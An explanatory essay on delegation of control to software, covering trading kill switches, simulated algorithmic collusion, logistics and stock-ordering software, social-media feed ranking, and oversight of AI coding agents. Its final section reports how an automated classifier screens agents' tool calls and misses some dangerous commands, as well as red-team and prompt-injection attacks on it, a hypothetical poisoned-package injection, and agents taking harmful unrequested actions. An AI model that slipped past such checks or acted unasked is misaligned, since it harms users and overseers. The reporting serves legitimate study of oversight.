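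ESMA began a review after a flash crash in the Nordic markets in May 2022. A trader at Citigroup in London had meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. He had been able to dismiss a pop-up containing 711 warnings without scrolling through them. The hard blocks, which nobody on the trading desk could lift, did more to prevent the mistake than having the trader approve the order by hand.

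*Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the EU's 2017 rules on algorithmic trading, requires firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, something Knight's staff couldn't do. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) calls an effective kill function essential for orderly markets. But a kill function doesn't affect trades that have already gone through, such as the 4 million at Knight.

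Exchanges have their own controls. PLANADVISER's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes the first version, which stopped trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. That rule acted only after the price had moved, whereas the present system, Limit Up-Limit Down, rejects trades outside a band around the average price of the past five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% on either side for most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for at least five minutes. The SEC also banned stub quotes, and SIFMA notes that market makers must now keep their quotes within a reasonable range of the current price. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops the US stock market for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020.

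Trading halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which people can buy and sell like shares. When the shares that a fund held stopped trading, nobody could be sure what the fund was worth, and some funds fell much further than their holdings did. Regulators have since adjusted the rules. Like the algorithms, the controls need maintenance, and people have so far fixed them after each failure.

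### Could a market return to human trading?

Stopping one algorithm is much easier than doing without algorithms altogether. When Knight's system failed, its clients sent their orders to other brokers, whose software was working. If every firm switched its software off, traders would have hardly any prices to trade at, as briefly happened with some shares in 2010.

People could not take over trading from machines at the present volume. In the second half of 1968, the New York Stock Exchange closed on most Wednesdays so that clerks could catch up on the paperwork from trading about 13 million shares a day. Knight's faulty system traded 30 times that daily volume in 45 minutes. Human trading could return only if investors traded far less or paid far more for each trade. Few people who have worked that way remain.

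Trading as a whole is therefore at something like the café chain's final stage, except that every firm is in the same position. A takeover would require this wider kind of dependence.

People couldn't run a market of the present size by hand, but this dependence is still weak evidence that a machine takeover is under way. Telephone companies can't go back to human switchboard operators either. Markets matter more than switchboards, since share prices influence which companies can raise money, but people decide what the trading software is for and how much it may risk. Regulators can narrow the range of prices at which shares may trade, cancel trades or close the market, and US exchanges closed for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

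### Software that learns to trade

All this assumes that people specify what a trading algorithm does. A learning algorithm develops its own strategy from the results of past trades, so its owners may not know what it has learned. The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that such a system might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make stress more likely. It also thought AI systems might collude or manipulate a market without their human managers intending or knowing it. In a February 2025 speech, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that AI agents told to maximise profit might settle on coordinated strategies that feed bubbles and crashes. Both were describing what could happen rather than reporting cases. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that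 most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI, so they might not have noticed any cases that had occurred.

ESMA is concerned that a firm may recalibrate a learning system many times, with each change too small to require a new test, until the system behaves quite differently from the version the firm tested. ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently classify AI trading as high-risk.

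In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested whether collusion could arise in a simulated market. A few informed traders know something about what an asset is worth, while others buy and sell for unrelated reasons. The price responds to everyone's combined orders, so an informed trader who buys heavily pushes it towards the asset's true value, which leaves less profit for all the informed traders. They would earn more as a group if they all traded cautiously, but each could gain at the others' expense by trading more.

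Learning algorithms played the part of the informed traders. Each algorithm kept a score for every order size it might choose in every situation, and after each round it updated the score of the order it had just placed:

new score = (1 − *a*) × old score + *a* × (profit + *r* × best score available in the next situation)

Here *a* sets how much one result changes the score, and *r* sets how much future profits count. The algorithm usually chose the order with the highest score but sometimes tried another at random. It could not communicate with the others, and its instructions did not mention cooperation.

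The algorithms nevertheless learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have under competition. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two mechanisms behind this, which they call artificial intelligence and artificial stupidity. The first operated when there was little random trading. An algorithm that traded too heavily moved the price noticeably, and the others responded by trading heavily themselves, which made the deviation unprofitable. The second operated when there was a lot of random trading, which made the price too noisy for that response. Heavy trading sometimes coincided with bad luck and led to a large loss. The algorithm then gave heavy trading a low score and rarely tried it again, so the score stayed too low. Since all the algorithms had this flaw in how they learned, they all stopped competing hard.

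The experiment shows that collusion can arise without an agreement, but not that it is happening. A real market has many more participants, their software differs, and conditions may change before an algorithm has practised for as many rounds as the simulated ones needed. If collusion did happen, the firms that own the algorithms would make more money and could switch them off at any time. Regulators would lose some control, because laws against collusion generally require evidence of an agreement, and there would be none. Other investors would be worse off because prices would be less accurate and trading would be harder.

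### Routes and the drivers who depart from them

There have been fewer official investigations of logistics than of trading, so more of the evidence comes from journalists, field studies and the companies themselves. Much of the software solves problems that a person could not solve exactly, such as finding the best order for a driver's deliveries. A driver with 120 deliveries can make them in 120 × 119 × … × 1 different orders, a number with 199 digits. In the 2010s, the delivery company UPS introduced ORION, a system that chooses a good order for each of its US drivers. UPS says it saves about 100 million miles of driving a year.

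In *At UPS, the Algorithm Is the Driver* (2015), the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some drivers could not understand why UPS's routing software had them deliver a parcel in a neighbourhood in the morning and return there with another in the afternoon. UPS's engineers had found in early tests that the shortest route was often impractical, because regular customers expected their deliveries at about the same time each day. They changed the system to accept some extra miles in return for more consistent routes. Drivers can still depart from a route, but UPS can see when they do. Their union's contract generally prevents UPS from dismissing a driver solely because of what its tracking system recorded, unless the driver was dishonest.

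Amazon has tried to learn from drivers who depart from their planned routes. In 2021 it released data on 9,184 past delivery routes for a competition with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and entrants had to predict the order in which experienced drivers would make their stops. Drivers often know things that the planning software doesn't, such as where they can park. Their corrections can therefore help train software that gives future drivers less reason to change its routes. That is good for deliveries, but a driver who has always followed good routes may never learn to plan one.

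### Who orders the stock?

Stock-ordering software predicts how much of each product a shop will sell, subtracts what is already there or on its way, and orders the difference plus a reserve. Shop managers often change these orders. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar et al., 2010) found that managers at a supermarket chain regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. They had good reason to, because the software ignored the work of unpacking deliveries.

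In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) let merchants overrule the software that chose which products to stock. The overrides reduced profits by nearly 6% overall, although they helped with products whose sales were still growing. A retailer that allows fewer overrides may therefore be giving up control or just preventing mistakes.

Amazon delegated more to software than most companies did. *How Amazon Automated Work and Put Its People to Better Use* (2020), by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, describes a programme called "Hands off the Wheel", which transferred forecasting, ordering and some negotiation with suppliers from retail managers to software. The managers could at first correct the software freely, but Amazon increasingly discouraged them from intervening. Many moved to other jobs in the company, often developing new products. To have people do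 its ordering again, Amazon would have to rebuild teams whose members now do other work, and the new teams would have to handle a much larger range of goods.

Companies rarely stop using logistics software voluntarily, but criminals have forced some to. In November 2024 a ransomware attack hit Blue Yonder, which supplies logistics and scheduling software to large retailers. The British supermarket chain Morrisons switched to a backup system for its fresh food, and Starbucks managers in North America recorded their staff's hours by hand. In April 2025 attackers broke into the retailer Marks & Spencer's systems. The company stopped taking online orders for about six weeks, and its food business switched to manual processes, which left shelves emptier and increased waste. It estimated that the attack would reduce operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and other savings.

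These attacks show that large retailers could keep their shops open without software they relied on, at a high but bearable cost. Marks & Spencer lost much more than its ordering software, so its losses were probably greater than the cost of taking back ordering alone. On the other hand, everyone knew that the systems would return, and running shops by hand for six weeks is much easier than doing so for years.

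### Did the software, the employer or the supplier gain control?

In Amazon's warehouses, software tells workers which items to fetch or pack and measures how quickly they do so. Documents that *The Verge* published in 2019 showed that Amazon had dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in roughly a year. A lawyer for the company wrote that the system generated warnings and dismissals automatically, without input from supervisors. Amazon said that supervisors could override it. The supervisors had thus lost some of their real authority, but Amazon, rather than the software, had chosen the productivity targets.

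Governments can limit the quotas that warehouses set for workers. A California law that took effect in 2022 requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and forbids quotas that prevent them from taking breaks or using the toilet. California fined Amazon $5.9 million under this law in 2024, and Amazon appealed.

Many employers use software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. For *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025), the OECD surveyed more than 6,000 managers at firms in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. A firm counted as a user even if its only tool recorded working hours, so these figures don't measure how many decisions the software makes.

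Suppliers gain control when a company rents software that it can't inspect or replace. Blue Yonder's customers did not choose when their systems stopped working or came back. In finance, ESMA expects a firm that uses another company's algorithm to be able to suspend it without that company's consent. Retailers have no equivalent rule, so they have to negotiate that right in their contracts.

In most of these cases the employer gained the control that workers lost. UPS can change what ORION optimises, and did so when the routes proved impractical. Amazon's retail managers lost their say over orders to colleagues who build and set the ordering software. The software would have gained control if an employer had wanted a different result but could neither change the software nor manage without it, and that did not happen in any of these cases. Some managers in the OECD's survey reported an early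 form of the problem. Of those whose firms used such tools, 27% said they could not easily follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable if the software made a wrong decision.

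## Who controls the systems that rank online content?

A retailer's managers can at least look up what their software has ordered. On a large social network, software called a recommender system selects different posts for each user, and usually nobody at the company looks at the selection. A recommender system is not an AI agent, but it does work that newspaper editors used to do, and for far more people.

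### How a feed puts posts in order

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its main feed, "For You". In the documentation for a May release, X (2026) describes what happens when someone opens the feed:

1. The system gathers candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others come from strangers whose posts a model has matched to the user's past activity.
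2. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts by people the user has blocked or muted.
3. A model predicts how likely the user is to respond to each remaining post in each of 15 ways, such as liking it, replying to it, pausing on it or reporting it.
4. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
5. It lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts by score and shows the highest. A last check removes spam and violent material.

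The formula in the fourth step is:

score = *w*₁ × *P*(action 1) + *w*₂ × *P*(action 2) + …

Here *P* is the predicted probability of an action and *w* is its weight. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

Suppose a platform could show a user a photo of a friend's garden or a complaint about a politician. The model predicts a 10% chance that she will like the photo and a 1% chance that she will reply to it. For the complaint, the figures are 4% and 3%.

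| Weight of a like | Weight of a reply | Score of the photo | Score of the complaint | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10 | Photo |
| 1 | 5 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19 | Complaint |

The order reverses if someone at the company raises the weight of a reply above that of three likes, even though the user and the predictions stay the same.

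The weights in real systems can differ greatly. Twitter's older formula gave a report a weight of about −369 and a reply that the post's author then responds to a weight of +75, according to helloai's newsletter article *X just open sourced its algorithm*. A 1% chance of a report therefore cancelled out a nearly 5% chance of such a reply.

People at the company decide which actions to predict, how much each one counts and what to filter out, but no person decides that the complaint should appear above the photo in this user's feed, or which parts of her history suggest that she will reply. Engineers used to have more influence on the predictions because they chose many of the facts the model used. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and now relies on a model that learns from what users liked, replied to and shared.

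That model's design is adapted from Grok-1, a large language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The model predicts what users will do; it doesn't read each post and judge its merits as a chatbot might. Separate software classifies posts by subject and looks for spam. X has delegated more of the prediction than before, but in the system it describes, the weights are still applied in a separate step, and people can change them.

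Outsiders can't check much of this. Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that Twitter adjusted its weights so often that it kept them out of the code it released in 2023 and had to publish them separately. The code did show that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Their reach didn't necessarily grow by the same factor, because it also depends on how users respond and how the system then reacts. Narayanan thought only Twitter could know the effect, and only if it had run a test. In May 2026 X added a small trained model that anyone can run. People can use it to see how the parts fit together, but not what the full system would show a particular person.

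### Facebook's new weights in 2018

Facebook's experience shows how much the weights matter. In January 2018 it began ranking posts by what it called "meaningful social interactions". The company said it wanted people to see more from friends and family and to have more conversations. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* points out that it also had a commercial reason, because users had become less active. The article quotes the point values that the *Wall Street Journal* found in internal documents: one for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, with further adjustments for how close the two people were. A post that started one long argument could therefore outrank one that 25 people had liked.

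Facebook built the first version of the ranking change in just over a month, according to a CNN report that KVIA carried. According to an internal note, staff asked how they could use rigorous research to decide "what weight should go on a like vs a comment" in so little time. A spokeswoman replied that Facebook had done a good deal of research for the change, had tested several versions, and had already used likes, comments and shares for ranking.

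The side effects appeared within a year or so. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* reports that political parties in the EU, Taiwan and India told Facebook's researchers the change had "forced them to skew negative" in their posts. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official in 2018 that junk science and disturbing news were doing well and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report from outside the company that found that articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages.

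Starting in 2017, Facebook counted every emoji reaction as five likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Its researchers found in 2018 that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation or abuse, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. The company eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. The change did not affect how much people used Facebook, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blogger's note on the *Post*'s report. Mark Zuckerberg resisted some other proposed fixes because he feared they would reduce engagement.

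This resembles Wiener's bottle factory. Facebook asked for interaction and got it, including kinds it later said it didn't want. The company could correct the error by changing a number, but was slow to do so, partly because the error was profitable. Changing the number also doesn't undo the ways others adapted to the old one. Political parties that have learned to campaign by attacking each other may continue to do so.

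### Experiments with changed feeds

Whether ranking changes what people think is harder to establish. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest test, which took place around the 2020 US election. The researchers gave randomly chosen users a feed with the newest posts first and compared them with users who kept the ranked feed. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram from October to December. Meta, which owns both platforms, cooperated but could not censor the results, according to Princeton SPIA (2023).

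People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less abuse. Their hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

This is good evidence that changing one person's feed for three months has little effect on their political feelings. It is weaker evidence about ranking as a whole, because everyone else kept writing posts for the ranked feed. If ranking has made political parties more negative, a user who switches to a chronological feed will still see negative posts, but in a different order. Meta had also taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed in the comparison may have been milder than usual.

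Twitter's ranking changed which posts people saw. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the newest tweets, and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. (A standard deviation measures how much tweets typically differ from one another, so these differences are noticeable but moderate.) Users liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, but they valued the political tweets in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations less than those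 in the chronological feed.

Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time with the ranked feed. The company was getting the engagement it wanted, partly by showing people political tweets they said they would rather not see.

Ranking posts by what users say they want has its own problems. Milli and colleagues also reordered the tweets by how much each user said she wanted to see them, which made the feed less angry and less partisan, but mainly by removing tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so they could not tell whether a larger pool would have included polite opponents whom users were happy to read.

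A third experiment changed the ranking without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, asked 1,256 X users to install a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and marked any post that showed at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others. The feeds of two control groups stayed unchanged.

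After a week, people who saw fewer such posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare changes of this size to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. The estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06), and nobody knows whether the effect would last. About three quarters of the participants noticed no difference in their experience of X. The researchers also found no significant change in how much people used X or liked or shared posts, although they could have missed a small one.

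The results can be reconciled because the studies changed the ranking in different ways. Guess and colleagues replaced the whole ranking, which reduced abuse but increased untrustworthy content, while Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they thought harmful. The second approach has more effect on hostility, but it requires someone to decide which posts count as harmful.

### Could the company, the user or the regulator take it back?

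A company can change its ranking weights whenever it wants. It can also stop ranking by predicted engagement, since most large platforms already have another feed. It can't have people choose the posts, because no staff could put together a separate feed for every user. Switching everyone to a chronological feed would be expensive, because people would spend less time on the platform and see fewer advertisements. A company that did this alone would probably lose users to its rivals. Smaller corrections seem much cheaper, judging by Facebook's change to the weight of the angry reaction and by Piccardi and colleagues' experiment.

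The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to let users choose a feed that doesn't depend on profiling. Profiling is the automated analysis of someone's personal data to predict what they will like. The option must be "directly and easily accessible" from the feed.

Only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the non-personalised feed, according to an EU official cited in Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper's account of a Politico report. Many of the other 99.8% surely prefer the personalised feed, because a video app with no data on its users can offer them little besides whatever is popular. Others may not know that the option exists, or may find it hard to keep. *We filed a complaint against Meta* (2025), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, objected that Facebook and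 Instagram users could not make the alternative feed their default. An Amsterdam court agreed in October 2025 that Meta's design was a "serious infringement of the autonomy" of its users. YouTube users can get recommendations without profiling only by switching off their viewing history, and the screens for creating an account don't mention this, according to *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) by EDRi, a network of rights groups. The 0.2% figure therefore doesn't measure how many people would leave the personalised feed if leaving were easy.

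A user who stays on a platform can press "not interested" under a video. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports that the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, thinks this does too little on TikTok. In the Commission's view, the system puts viewing time ahead of users' stated wish to see less of something. If the Commission is right, users of the button have formal authority over their feeds but little real authority.

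Leaving the ranked feed may also come too late to undo its effects. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts they discover there, so the ranked feed gradually shapes the chronological one. In an experiment reported in *Nature* in 2026, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues moved X users from one feed to the other for seven weeks. Those who moved to the ranked feed became more conservative on some political questions and followed more conservative activists. Moving users to the chronological feed had no comparable opposite effect, apparently because they kept following the accounts they had already found.

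Public authorities can act for all users at once, but they act slowly. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes" in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, writes that TikTok's alleged failures concern its duties to assess the risks of its recommender system and to take effective measures against them, and that the findings have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds.

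The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly ask for and to stop using viewing time to choose videos. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before any final decision, according to the Associated Press report *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, published by Boston 25 News. A fine could reach 6% of TikTok's annual revenue. But the investigation began more than two years ago, and the Commission had not yet fined TikTok in any of the five cases where it had accused the company of breaking EU rules.

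Regulators also depend on companies for information. The DSA requires platforms to explain the main reasons for their recommendations but not to publish how they weight individual factors, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission can demand more, and in October 2024 it asked YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok about the parameters their systems use, according to Reviglio and Fabbri's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*. In January 2026 it extended an older investigation of X to cover the new Grok-based ranking, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. By the time the Commission reaches a conclusion, X may have changed the system many times. Feeds have no equivalent of the mechanism that lets stock exchanges halt trading within seconds of a sudden fall in prices. One would be hard to design because there is no agreed measure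 of when a feed has gone wrong.

### Do machines or companies steer public attention?

The argument that machines already steer public attention is that nobody chooses what most people see. Facebook's staff did not intend to make political parties more negative, and learned only afterwards that they had. X's engineers no longer specify which facts about a user matter for ranking. Kulveit and colleagues worry that culture could drift away from what people value. Political tweets that spread even though readers say they don't want them are a small example.

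There is a stronger case that companies control these systems. People set the weights that determine what gets promoted, mostly for commercial reasons. Twitter promoted posts by users who paid, and Facebook kept some settings after its staff had warned about them. When Facebook changed the weight of the angry reaction, harmful posts spread less, as intended. Like UPS with its delivery routes, these companies could still change what their software did. Users have clearly lost some control over what they see, but most of that control has gone to the companies.

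However, the companies have only coarse control over these systems. They choose what the ranking models reward, then learn from complaints and experiments what kind of content that choice has promoted. Even if they all came to depend on engagement ranking so heavily that none could drop it alone without losing ground to competitors, a regulator could require them all to change together. The slowness of regulators therefore matters more to control of these systems than the sophistication of the ranking models.

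Language models could also weaken the companies' control. A company might replace the weights with a written instruction to show people what is good for them, and let a model decide what that means. The company could still rewrite the instruction, but it would no longer have a weight for replies that an engineer could lower from 5 to 2 or a regulator could order set to zero.

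## How much software work is delegated to AI agents, and who checks it?

People use AI agents more in software than in any other field. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Programmers have long checked one another's work line by line, which a social network's staff can't do for every post its software selects. Many companies let nobody add code to a product until a colleague has read it.

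The share of software work done by AI agents varies by setting. By June 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, produced 4.5% of all public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the website where most programmers share code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At some software companies, AI now writes about 90% of changes.

### From instruction to finished change

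Suppose a programmer at the café chain learns that its app sometimes charges customers twice. She describes the fault to a coding agent, which works roughly like this:

1. The agent searches the app's files for the code that handles payments, and may propose a plan.
2. It edits a file or runs a command. Each use of a tool is known as a tool call.
3. It reads the result, such as a failed test, and chooses the next tool call. It repeats this until the tests pass or it needs to ask a question.
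4. It submits its edits as a pull request, which is a proposal to add them to the chain's shared code.
5. A colleague or another program reviews the pull request. If the team accepts it, they merge it into the shared code and release a new version of the app.

The programmer can reject the agent's plan, refuse a tool call if the agent asks for permission, or interrupt the agent while it works. Her colleague can reject the pull request. After the merge, the team can still revert the change, but this only restores the earlier code. Any customers the app overcharged in the meantime would still need refunds.

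One task may take hundreds of tool calls but produce a single pull request. Some programmers approve every tool call and barely read the result, while others let the agent run freely and study the pull request closely. A figure for one kind of check therefore doesn't measure how carefully people check the work overall.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic used two kinds of data in its study of autonomy. It could follow sessions in Claude Code from start to finish, but these came from a single product. It also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its programming interface, through which thousands of other organisations run their own agents. These calls covered more fields, but the researchers couldn't group them into sessions. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude classify the data instead of reading it themselves.

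One study measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest turns grew. The length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 rose from just under 25 minutes at the end of September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

The increase in turn length was gradual, whereas new models arrived on particular dates, so Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause. Regular users were probably also trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious tasks, it said. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do the same work in less time.

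Experience made a clearer difference. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

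That interpretation is plausible, but the higher interruption rate is weaker evidence for it than it seems. A beginner who approves each step can refuse a bad command when the agent asks, so she has less need to interrupt. Interruption rates therefore don't measure how often each group corrects the agent. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and many interruptions aren't responses to errors. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step herself. If the same proportions held for experienced users, they would correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns.

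Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled (by Claude's own classification). We would expect this if people were sensibly giving a better agent more freedom. We might also expect it if they were becoming complacent, though the success rate would then be less likely to rise.

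People supervised complex work less closely than simple work. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. These questions give people a chance to correct the work, but only when the agent detects its own uncertainty.

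80% of the sampled tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73%, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude sometimes misclassified calls as having human involvement, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper limits. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

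The 0.8% figure is reassuring about most individual actions, but agents take many actions. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, which they surely aren't, an agent would take two on average in 250 tool calls. The figure also measures only whether people can undo an action, not whether they could do without the agent.

The study is stronger evidence that experienced users have changed how they supervise agents than that supervision has collapsed. It doesn't include a count of the errors that users should have stopped but didn't.

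### An automated check becomes the default

Anthropic published an experiment of that kind in August 2026, when it announced that most Claude Code users would no longer have to approve tool calls. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the change, which applied to new sessions on individual and team subscriptions from 14 August. In auto mode, a separate model called a classifier checks each tool call before it runs and is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems.

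When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants to take one of them has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. On 22 October the company said it would make auto mode the default in most other Claude apps the following week. Users can switch it off for themselves, and administrators can switch it off for a whole organisation.

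Anthropic justified the change partly by noting that users approved 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove users were careless, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve those too. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they do read some of what it proposes.

The experiment is better evidence. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session it replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ever ran.) This is close to the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommended for testing reviewers. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

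| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. Fatigue made them worse, but most weren't reading carefully even at the start. They also refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so having a tester review everything the classifier let through would have raised the share caught from 89% to just under 90%.

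The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer protecting her company's database might read more carefully, though she would also see far more requests in a year than they did. The result also doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, had at least one blocked action in about 10% of its sessions, but it's unclear how many of those blocks were justified.

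Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the difference may partly reflect who used auto mode and for what. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

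Another test covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With auto mode's protection switched off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against the latest models. The test is therefore good evidence that the latest models resist such attacks, but it shows little about how much the protection adds.

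The day after the announcement, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands (Willison, 2026). He wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He imagined a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running its tests, using a second package that also secretly steals data. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would catch this. He responded by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

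Auto mode, the new default, adds a check for many users who previously had none. A quarter of interactive sessions already began in a mode that skipped permission requests, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands.

### What users give up with the approval

A programmer who approves each tool call delegates the work but keeps the decision to go ahead. In auto mode she delegates that decision too, and hears mainly about cases where the agent can't find an acceptable way to continue. She keeps her formal authority because she can still interrupt the agent or change the mode. If the testers are typical, she had little real authority even when she approved each call, so she gives up less than the change from human to automated approval suggests.

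However, a classifier may overlook the same kind of command for everyone, whereas distracted programmers overlook different ones. An attacker who discovers a command that the classifier allows could therefore use it against many users at once. The same consistency makes the classifier easier to correct, and faster to improve than the attention of many programmers. Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking the classifier, and after Anthropic made changes, its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

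As in the factories Bainbridge described, the user takes over only when something unusual happens, and by then she may not have examined a command for weeks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is sensible advice, but it works only if they are still able to do it.

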